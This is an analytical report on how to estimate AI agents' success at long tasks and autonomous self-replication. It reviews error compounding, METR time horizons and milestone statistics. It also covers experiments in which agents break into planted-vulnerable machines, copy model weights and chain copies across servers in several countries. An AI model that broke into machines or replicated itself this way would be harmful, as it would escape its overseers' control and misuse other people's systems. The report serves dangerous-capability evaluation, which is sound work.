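Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so a failure meant the model had carried out a known procedure wrongly.

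All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result, but Qwen3-32B started well above that. The researchers confirmed that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered two reasons a model might make more errors as a task goes on. The growing length of the text might make the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate these, they rewrote the model's history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, very large models were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of wrong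 answers rose, their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will follow a series of errors with more errors.

Larger models were no less prone to it. But when the Qwen3 models used the mode trained to reason at length before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current agents mostly reason this way, so the experiment doesn't establish that their hazard rises during a task. It does show that an agent's hazard can depend on its own history, which a test that starts from a clean setup can't detect.

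Removing old turns from the model's history also reduced the problem. This works for adding numbers because the model needs only the latest total, but a replicating agent that discarded its history might lose the credentials for a machine it had just obtained. Asking models to check their own totals had mixed results, partly because they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

In a further test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and any single error made the answer wrong, these lengths would correspond to pass rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per step. Ordinary component scores would not show differences that small, but the longest list was 18 times the length of the shortest.

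Adding numbers is very different from running servers, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgments are subjective.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes outcomes as bimodal, meaning that a run either goes well or derails badly, and researchers can't yet predict which. If so, multiplying average pass rates would underestimate how many runs succeed, as it does when some environments are harder than others.

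### Time horizons and months of operation

A 16-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes humans. METR rejects reading it as 16 hours of unattended work, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The time horizon also doesn't limit how long an agent can keep working. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

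METR's original chart gives little direct information about work lasting weeks or months. Measurements above 16 hours on its task suite are unreliable, and a month of full-time human work is about ten times that long. Estimates below that limit were already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The last model METR added to the chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026.

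METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evaluations of public models and warn in their title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Weak judgment is relevant to persistence as well as to research, because an agent operating alone for months would have to make many decisions without an automatic check on the result.

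METR's tasks also leave out much of what would make replication hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: computers score every task, the agent meets no other agents, few tasks require it to manage a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. A copy in the real world would have to manage limited money while people might be looking for it, and one mistake could get it removed.

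The tasks that AI systems can reliably complete may be much shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on in-house tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Both the estimates and the extrapolations are uncertain, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that a benchmark horizon applies unchanged to messy work.

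Keeping a copy running is probably closer to a long series of short jobs than to one very long task. Suppose a copy has to do one small job each day, such as paying a bill or restarting a service, and shuts down for good if it fails. A copy that is 99% reliable has a 40% chance of lasting 90 days, and one that is 99.9% reliable has a 91% chance. If the copy shuts down only after failing two days in a row, and failures on different days are independent, 99% reliability gives it about a 99% chance of lasting 90 days. How long a copy lasts depends less on its 50% horizon than on its reliability at short jobs and how much time it has to correct a failure.

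METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and even a few broken tasks could distort it. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold doesn't address reliable performance. This objection is fair when the question is whether an agent could persist, but it has less force when the question is whether an agent could make a single copy, since one that succeeds half the time can already do that.

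Some hazards depend on calendar time, not on the difficulty of the work. A copy that makes no errors can still be lost when the owner replaces the machine or a routine security scan finds the copy. If the chance of this is 2% per day, half of all copies are gone after about 34 days and 84% after 90 days. A longer time horizon changes those numbers only if the agent uses its greater ability to avoid removal or to make new copies sooner.

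## Estimating an end-to-end rate from milestones

When an agent rarely completes an operation, its success rate is hard to estimate by counting successes. If it replicates in 1% of complete runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 runs will include no successes. The evaluator could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the true rate would take about 2,500 long, supervised runs.

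A milestone is a checkable intermediate point in an end-to-end run, such as a server that responds. An evaluator can restart the agent from each milestone many times, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply these rates to estimate the end-to-end success rate. This takes far fewer resources than measuring that rate from full runs, but the estimate depends on the states from which the agent restarts and on whether a successful run has to pass every milestone.

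### Which pass rates to multiply

If every successful run must pass milestones M₁ to Mₙ in order, then

end-to-end rate = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given all the earlier ones)

Each factor after the first is a conditional pass rate, so the identity holds even when the steps are dependent.

The identity adds no information when applied only to complete runs. Suppose 50 of 100 runs pass the first milestone, 10 of those pass the second and 1 of those passes the third. The product is 50/100 × 10/50 × 1/10, which equals the 1 success in 100 that the evaluator had already counted. The benefit comes from giving the later steps more attempts than they would get in complete runs.

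*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to multiply the wrong rates. It tested coding agents on 100 chains of related software bugs, with about three bugs per chain. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers corrected the code before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier changes. Cubing 36.5% for a three-bug chain predicts that agents in the second condition would complete about 5% of chains, but they completed 17.0%.

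The 36.5% includes bugs that the agents faced in code they had already broken, because chains continued after a failed fix, so it is not a conditional pass rate. The rate from corrected code predicts 20%, which is much closer to the actual result. Some of the gap also comes from averaging over several models and over easy and hard chains.

### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for AI agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and used it on self-proliferation tasks. It has four steps:

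1. Choose milestones that every success must pass, in a fixed order.
2. Prepare a starting state for each step, as if the agent had already completed the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions for this.
3. Run the agent several times from each starting state and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. Multiply the pass rates.

One of their tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, suits the method well because its steps seem to have only one possible order. The agent has to download the software, then create a wallet, then generate an address.

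Suppose the true conditional pass rates are 50%, 20% and 10%, so the end-to-end rate is 1%. If the evaluator makes mᵢ independent attempts at step i, whose conditional pass rate is qᵢ, then the squared relative standard error of the estimate is approximately

(1 − q₁)/(m₁q₁) + … + (1 − qₙ)/(mₙqₙ)

With 33 attempts at each step, this comes to (1 + 4 + 9)/33, or 0.42, with a square root of 0.65. The table compares three ways of using about 100 runs.

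| Design | Relative standard error | Chance that the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 complete runs | 1.0 | 37% |
| 33 attempts at each step | 0.65 | 3% |
| 17, 33 and 50 attempts | 0.60 | 0.6% |

The last design gives more attempts to the harder steps. The formula slightly understates the error for small samples, and the exact values for the two milestone designs are 0.69 and 0.63. The milestone runs are also shorter, since each covers only one step.

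*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) proves that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the plain count if each milestone gets as many attempts as the plain count gets complete runs. If the two designs instead get the same total effort, the advantage can disappear. With two steps at 90% each, and equal costs per step attempted, they are almost equally precise. Milestones are therefore worth using mainly when success is rare. Variance measures only the noise from limited sampling, so an estimate can be precise and still wrong.

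### Expert best-of-N

An agent that never passes some milestone gets an estimate of zero, which isn't very informative. In such cases, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert help the agent through and measured how much help it needed. Each time the agent had to act, the evaluator sampled N possible actions from the model and sorted them by the probability the model assigned them. The expert picked the first one that looked likely to make progress.

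When the expert picks the action in position i, the choice counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first action counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6. The evaluator converts the bits into a probability by multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the choices. If the expert picks the first action twice and the third once, the help totals 5.6 bits and the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

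Even the model's first proposed action counts as only a 50% chance of success. Højmark and colleagues point out that if nearly every action the model proposes would work, the right factor is close to 1. Ten such steps in a row would give an estimate of about 0.1% for a task that the agent almost always completes. No table for converting bits to success rates can correct this, because adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, adds a bit without changing the success rate. With enough trivial steps, an easy task receives as many bits as a hard one.

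The formula can also err in the other direction. If only one of 16 proposed actions would work but it happens to be sorted first, the formula still counts this as a 50% chance.

The expert also has to recognise progress, which can be difficult. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a human and several AI models mark the first mistake in failed coding runs, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked steps. The agent's measured chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps they tested. Finding mistakes in hindsight differs from choosing the next action, but both require judging how an action affects the agent's chance of success.

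### Tests against counted successes

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on tasks easy enough that they could also count successes. The ten tasks, which included debugging a program and following puzzles through a series of folders, had two to eight milestones each. They ran most tasks on GPT-4o and the easier ones on GPT-3.5. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Unlike Phuong and colleagues, they started the agent at each later milestone from one of its own successful attempts at the previous one, chosen at random. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step.

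The researchers counted complete successes in two ways. The strict count required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. The other required only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone correct | Final answer correct | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
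| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten | 44% | 46% | 58% | 3% |

The milestone method did well against the strict count, with only one task's rate falling outside its 97.5% interval. When runs were scored by final answers, seven of the ten rates were above their intervals. Two of those seven were above by less than two percentage points, well within the noise of 100 runs, but the rates for the scavenger hunt and the freon task were above by about 30 and 26 points.

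The milestone estimates were too low because agents found other ways to reach the answer. They could do steps in a different order, skip one, guess an intermediate result or forget to submit the result. In one calculation, the agent used marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour the researchers expected.

A milestone estimate measures the success rate of only one route. This could matter a great deal for replication, because an agent can get a machine by renting one or by taking one over. If an agent replicates in 1% of runs through the listed milestones and in another 3% by some other route, its end-to-end rate is 4%, and repeating the listed milestones will never reveal the other 3%.

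Expert best-of-N did far worse, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. In the simplest task, "double then double", the agent had to keep doubling a number over eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what picking the first action eight times would give (0.5⁸). The researchers even left failed expert runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

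Another method is to have the expert count the share of proposed actions that would make progress, then multiply those shares. On the scavenger hunt, this gave 37%, close to the strict count of 46%. The estimate still depends on the expert's judgment, and an action that looks useless might have led to progress.

### When clean starts give too high an estimate

The bias that Højmark and colleagues found makes an agent look less capable than it is, but starting each step from a correct, human-prepared state can have the opposite effect. A prepared state has no hidden faults, and its history has no earlier errors for the model to imitate, as models did in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. Starting this way may also show the agent what to do next or give it a fresh budget of time and messages at every step.

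Suppose half of the runs that pass the first milestone leave a fault that the check misses and that makes the second step impossible. If the agent passes the second step 20% of the time from a clean state, it passes only 10% of the time when it continues from its own work. In the earlier example, the clean-start estimate would be 1%, but the true rate would be 0.5%. Faults like this are common in software work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 318 of 663 later failures in one *ChainSWE* setting were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code.

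The "agent script" task shows how much the starting state can matter. The agent passed the first milestone in only 7 of 100 attempts, mostly with poor solutions, and starting the second step from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, implying that the second step's pass rate rose from roughly 1% to 55%. The strict count of 1% lies between the two estimates, but it rests on a single success and is compatible with anything from 0.03% to 5.4%, so it doesn't show which estimate was better.

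Testing each step from a clean start can underestimate the end-to-end rate. Real runs that reach the later steps come mostly from easy environments, which raises the conditional pass rates on those steps. The agent's earlier work can also help. In a few of the combinations that Jin and colleagues tested, agents completed more chains when they built on their own fixes than when they started from corrected code.

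The conditional pass rate also depends on which agent produced the starting state. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) expresses the success rate as an arrival rate times a completion rate, and measures the two by having one version of a model continue from states another version reached. In a simulated household, the model came within two actions of success about six times as often after reinforcement learning as before it. An evaluator who starts a new model from an old model's states to save money would miss any improvement in how often the new model gets that far, and might test it on states it would never produce.

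Clean starts are most reasonable when each step needs only a small, fully known input. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates accuracy per step on a disk-moving puzzle by testing a random sample of steps from known-correct positions. Every agent gets the same strategy in its prompt, so the right answer to each step is known in advance. The error rate stayed stable as the researchers added disks. Clean starts are less well suited to replication, because credentials, half-finished installations and old mistakes carry over between steps.

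Peng and colleagues propose measuring the mismatch with what they call the horizon residual. The evaluator multiplies the pass rates from prepared states to get an expected end-to-end rate, then takes the logarithm of the expected rate divided by the observed one. For an agent that passes each of four steps 80% of the time from prepared states, the expected rate is 41%. If it completes 10% of real runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, so the expected rate was about four times the observed one. If the evaluator also records each step's pass rate among the real runs that reach it, the residual splits into one term per step. These terms show where the shortfall appears, though an earlier step may have caused it.

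### Ten failures at every milestone

Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a self-proliferation task called "Implement paper". They ran each model ten times from each of four milestones, and neither model reached the next milestone without help. From a Bayesian calculation that started by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, they reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance that a complete run succeeds. We can't infer anything about current models from this result, but the calculation is still worth understanding.

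Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed the forty failures with frequentist statistics. Their method implies an upper limit on the success rate of about one in 16,600 per complete run, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failed complete runs would give a limit of 8.8%, or about one in 11. The first limit is so much lower mostly because the method assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone stays low whatever has happened before.

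A shared cause would violate that assumption. Suppose the agent passes every milestone in 8.8% of environments and none in the rest. If each attempt used a fresh environment, forty failures would be just as likely as under the first calculation, but the agent would complete 8.8% of its runs.

The limit also applies only to a single run, whereas a real agent could keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its total chance of success could reach 1%, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. They got 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

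The second case is often closer to replication, since an account stays open after a failed installation. In the example with pass rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, an agent that keeps its progress needs 17 attempts on average (2 + 5 + 10), while one that starts over after every failure needs 160. Both agents have an end-to-end rate of 1%, so an evaluator should also report how much progress an agent loses when it fails.

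### Newer methods for rare successes

Restarting an agent from its own states requires rebuilding those states exactly. Shen and colleagues did this for coding agents by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container and checking that every result matched. They then let the agent continue from many points in a run and counted successes. This avoids unrealistically clean states, but it took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and they could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs. The rest printed values that changed between executions. A run that involves an outside cloud provider would be even harder to repeat.

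Other researchers are adapting older statistical methods. Højmark and colleagues noted that the milestone method is related to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities, and suggested borrowing more from that field. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly keeps the samples closest to the rare event and generates new ones from them. This method produced fewer estimates of zero than the methods it was compared with. The paper also proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which makes sense when the rare event is dangerous.

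Importance sampling, another such method, draws samples from a modified model that produces the event more often, then weights each success by how much less likely it was under the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this method to rare model outputs, with agents as part of its motivation. The main danger is that the modified model may rarely take a route that the original would often take, making the estimate far too low. Predefined milestones can also miss such a route and lead to the same underestimate.

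*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such work on language models as "still in its infancy". These methods would be harder to use on replication than on text alone, because the evaluator would have to copy the machines and accounts as well as the conversation.

### Choosing and reporting an estimate

Complete runs are the best evidence when enough of them succeed to estimate a rate. Ten successes give a relative standard error of about 0.3, which is precise enough for most judgments. If none of n runs succeeds, the evaluator should report an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, not a rate of zero.

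A milestone estimate is most trustworthy when the steps are hard to avoid or reorder and the agent restarts from varied states that it reached itself. The report should name the route, describe the starting states and budgets, and give the raw counts for every step. The interval should extend further above the estimate than below it. For example, with a relative standard error of 0.65, an estimate of 1% has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 3.6%.

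That interval is too narrow if many restarts share a few starting states. In the "agent script" task, 100 attempts at the second step came from only seven states, so they carried much less information than 100 independent attempts. Resampling the starting states along with the attempts gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty. If the evaluator used prepared states, repeating some steps from states the agent reached itself would show how much the choice of states affects the results.

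Peng and colleagues recommend fixing the milestones and calculating the prediction before any complete runs, then repeating the calculation with other reasonable sets of milestones. If some sets predict more than the observed rate and others less, the evaluator should report the whole range. Expert best-of-N is useful for recording where an agent needed help and how much, measured in bits, but evaluators shouldn't convert the bits into a probability.

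Milestone estimates are hardest to check against complete runs when success is rare, which is also when they are most needed. In the 1% example, comparing the estimate with 100 complete runs could easily miss a tenfold error. The comparison would be much more precise on an easier version of the same operation, where the agent succeeds perhaps a third of the time. A good match there would support using the same milestones on the hard version, provided that the agent fails for similar reasons on both.

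## Where complete runs fail when the components pass

The most detailed counts of complete replication runs come from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In more than 1,000 experiments, an agent had to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The researchers tracked eight milestones per run. In the break-in phase, the agent finds the target's web application, obtains login details, logs in and gains full access to the machine. In the copying phase, it finds the model files, copies the weights across, starts a server to run them and gets an answer from the copy.

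Most of the models were good at breaking in, but many runs that got that far still ended without a working copy. The counts from complete runs give the pass rate for each step among the runs that reached it, which shows where runs failed. Air and colleagues didn't also test each step from a clean start, so the counts can't show how wrong a judgment of the whole operation based on separate tests would have been.

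### Losses at the handoff

Air and colleagues split the job between two agents when they tested the open-weight Qwen models. The first agent broke in, then started a second one, gave it the login details and told it to make the copy. Breaking in uses up much of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so the researchers left the copying to a second agent that started with an empty window.

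The table shows how many runs reached each point on the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Point reached | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 47 | 31 | 48 |
| Gained full access | 30 (64%) | 25 (81%) | 28 (58%) |
| Started the second agent | 15 | 10 | 27 |
| Found the model files | 12 (26%) | 7 (23%) | 27 (56%) |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 4 | 27 |
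| Started the server | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Got an answer from the copy | 9 (19%) | 4 (13%) | 16 (33%) |

Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at the handoff. Half of its runs with full access have no record of a second agent, although the first agent had instructions in its prompt not to stop until it had started one. When a second agent started, it made a working copy in 9 of 15 runs (60%). If one had started in every run with full access and succeeded at the same rate, the end-to-end rate would have been 38% instead of 19%.

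Qwen3.6-35B started a second agent in only 40% of the runs where it had full access. Qwen3.6-27B, using the same software and hardware, did so in 27 of 28 runs, and its failures came later, when it tried to start the server. So the number of runs that fail because the job is split between two agents depends on the model.

The three models' ranking on full access is the reverse of their ranking on working copies. The samples are small, so chance could explain some of this. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the break-in would have judged the model that was worst at replicating to be the best at it.

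The second agent also had none of the information the first had gathered. It failed to find the model files in 3 of 15 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 3 of 10 with Qwen3.6-35B, although the files were on the machine it was running on. This looks like lost context, as when the 2023 agents delegated work without passing on account credentials, but a single agent might also have missed the files.

Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to full context windows and file transfers that timed out, "rather than capability limits". That distinction is hard to accept for a complete run, because an agent that can't keep a long job within its context window won't replicate. The distinction still matters for forecasting, since better software around the model could fix both problems quickly.

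### Gaps that closed between model generations

The Claude and GPT models did the whole job as single agents, with no handoff. They couldn't copy their own weights because those weights are closed, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results therefore measure the ability to break in and install a model, which is less than self-replication.

| Model | Began the task | Gained full access | Copied the weights | Started the server | Got an answer |
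|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |

All six models gained full access in more than 90% of runs, yet their end-to-end success rates ranged from 0% to 81%. Nearly all of this variation came from the copying phase.

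The weakest step changed from one Claude model to the next. Opus 4 mostly failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them, but got an answer from only 6 of the 26 servers it started. Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5 and nine months after Opus 4, copied the weights in every run that reached that step and got an answer from 29 of 34 servers. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together copied the weights in 42 runs but started only one server, while GPT-5.4 started 12.

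Late steps remain almost untested until an agent can get past the earlier ones. A forecaster working from Opus 4's results would have known very little about the last step, because only four runs reached it. Two of them passed, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. If the next model had always copied the weights and otherwise stayed the same, its end-to-end rate would have been about 24%. Opus 4.5 eliminated most of the failures to copy the weights but reached only 16%, because it did much worse at the last step than Opus 4 had in those four runs.

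Averaging the eight milestone rates would hide most of the end-to-end failures. Opus 4 has an average milestone rate of 67% but an end-to-end rate of 6%. The corresponding rates are 84% and 16% for Opus 4.5, and 95% and 81% for Opus 4.6.

For Opus 4.5, starting a server was a poor sign that the copy worked. The prompts told the agents to continue until they had confirmed that it did. We can't tell from the counts whether the agents stopped without checking or found a fault they couldn't repair. The fault could also have come from an earlier step, if some weights were missing, for example. Evaluators should therefore define milestones by whether the result works rather than whether the agent took an action.

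### How refusals change the rates

Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of its 124 runs on the first target. Its 19% success rate excludes those refusals and comes from 9 successes in the other 47 runs. Over all 124 runs the rate is 7%, which measures how often the model did the task when asked, given this particular mix of prompts. The 19% is probably a better guide to its ability.

Refusals also affect comparisons between models. Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, because both succeeded in 33% of runs without refusals. Over all runs, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% and GPT-5.4 in 15%, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the prompt framed the task, so a different set of prompts could have widened or closed this gap.

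### Copies that make further copies

To test a second hop, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed a working copy, then had that copy attack a new target. They repeated this for a third hop. The table gives the share of Qwen3.5-122B's runs that ended in a working copy.

| Hop | All runs | Excluding refusals | Among runs with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 124 (7%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
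| Second | 10 of 114 (9%) | 10 of 114 (9%) | 10 of 107 (9%) |
| Third | 6 of 421 (1%) | 6 of 94 (6%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |

Air and colleagues' conclusion that the copies mostly kept the agent's capabilities holds for breaking in, but the copies were much worse at making another copy. Excluding refusals, the share of runs with full access rose from 64% on the first hop to 94% and 96% on the later ones. Among runs that copied the weights, all 9 ended with a working copy on the first hop, but only 10 of 22 did on the second and 6 of 16 on the third.

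The later copies may have done worse because they worked from machines that another agent had set up, with varying file locations, startup scripts and settings. But the targets also changed between hops, and the last milestone was stricter in chain runs because the new copy also had to start the next agent. Running the second hop from a freshly prepared machine would help separate these explanations.

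In another version of the experiment, the agents had to start each further hop themselves instead of relying on the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B did so in 1 of 16. Air and colleagues call these rates close to the standard ones. That seems generous for Qwen3.5-122B, whose rate was 6% here and 19% in the standard version, although chance could explain the difference.

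Multiplying the rates for the three hops, excluding refusals, gives about 0.1%, or one complete chain in roughly 900 attempts. However, Air and colleagues got a complete three-hop chain from the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. They started it with a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different planted weakness, and no human intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

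Air and colleagues write that they launched the model "once" for this chain. That could mean that their only attempt succeeded, or just that nobody restarted the agent during the successful attempt. They don't say how many attempts they made. At this model's first-hop success rate of 33%, three hops in a row would succeed about 4% of the time, so succeeding on the only attempt would have been lucky unless these hops were easier. The chain shows that three hops are possible on separate machines, but not how often a run would succeed.

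### Steps that the experiment left out

Each target stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them and had one planted weakness of low difficulty. The targets had no intrusion detection or other defensive layers. The prompt named the target, which already had the processors and disk space the copy needed.

In the real world, an agent would first have to find such a machine. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it. If, hypothetically, an agent found a suitable machine one time in ten, Opus 4.6's end-to-end rate of 81% would fall to 8%. A closed model would also need to obtain its own weights.

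The experiment could also underestimate some abilities, because Air and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models for replication or optimise the prompts and scaffolds for particular open-weight models. Either change might have raised success rates on the steps they tested.

### When researchers supply the access

Replication is much easier when the agent doesn't have to break in. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, researchers at Fudan University built agents from 32 open-weight models and told each to copy itself into a new container. Each agent had a key for requesting the container and was given ten trials, with a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours depending on the model's size. A trial succeeded if the copy's model server and agent program were running and the copy responded to a greeting.

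Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The two best, which used Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded less often, but the paper gives its rate as 10% in the introduction and 30% in the results.

The 70% is fairly close to Qwen3.5-122B's 60% in the runs where a second agent started. Both figures measure roughly the same task, making a copy on a machine the agent can already use. Qwen3.5-122B's end-to-end rate was much lower because it often failed to get that far. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and software.

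The Fudan researchers contrast their results with earlier component tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which models completed few of the key subtasks. They argue that those tests didn't bring out the models' full ability, and that their own task covers the same skills in a single run. Weak elicitation may well be part of the explanation, but tests of the same skill can also differ greatly in difficulty. For example, the Fudan task and RepliBench both include obtaining computing power, but the Fudan agent only had to use a key from its prompt, while one of RepliBench's tasks was an identity check that every model failed.

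*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compares the Fudan study with RepliBench. Three of the review's authors rated how well each study measured replication, how much of replication it covered, and how far its results would carry over to the real world. They rated both studies reasonable for measurement and "proceed with caution" for the other two. The review calls the Fudan study "weakly plausible" evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench "weakly implausible" evidence. Under its rules, this conflict makes the overall verdict "speculative".

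That verdict describes the evidence and isn't a probability. It also makes the results seem to conflict more than they do, because both can be true. A model may be able to copy itself onto a machine it can already use, but be unable to rent one or stay on it for long. The review itself describes the studies as complementary, since RepliBench tests many separate tasks and the Fudan study tests fewer, more integrated ones. Separate verdicts on obtaining access, making a copy and persisting would be more useful than one label for all three.

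The reviewers searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they didn't rate the experiments by Air and colleagues. A third study with the same ratings as the Fudan one might change the verdict to "weakly plausible". Neither the two studies they rated nor the later experiments showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI has scored the same models on single cybersecurity tasks and on complete attacks, which allows another comparison. The attacks cover only part of replication, since they end when the agent controls a network, before it makes any copy. According to AISI, even its expert-level single tasks test skills "in isolation", so it built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that can be taken over in 32 steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports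 that a human would need about 20 hours.

In AISI's results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single tasks. It finished the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Compounding the 73% success rate on single expert-level tasks doesn't give a completion rate of 3 in 10. If all 32 steps were as hard as those tasks, the model would complete them all about once in 24,000 attempts (0.73³²). Completing 3 in 10 requires a success rate of about 96% per step, so most of the steps must be much easier than the single tasks.

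The failures also weren't spread evenly over the steps. The seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. With a constant 96% chance of success per step, they would have averaged about 12. This suggests that the harder steps come late in the attack, or that problems build up. Some attempts may have run out of budget, since Infosecurity Magazine notes that more computation might have improved the result.

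In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. On The Last Ones, the average pass rate per step only has to rise by about two percentage points, from 96.3% to 98.4%, to go from 3 completions in 10 to 6. But with so few attempts, the difference between the two versions could be chance.

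Component scores and complete runs sometimes agree. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the April version of Mythos Preview. The two models also scored similarly on AISI's hardest single tasks, with 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today.

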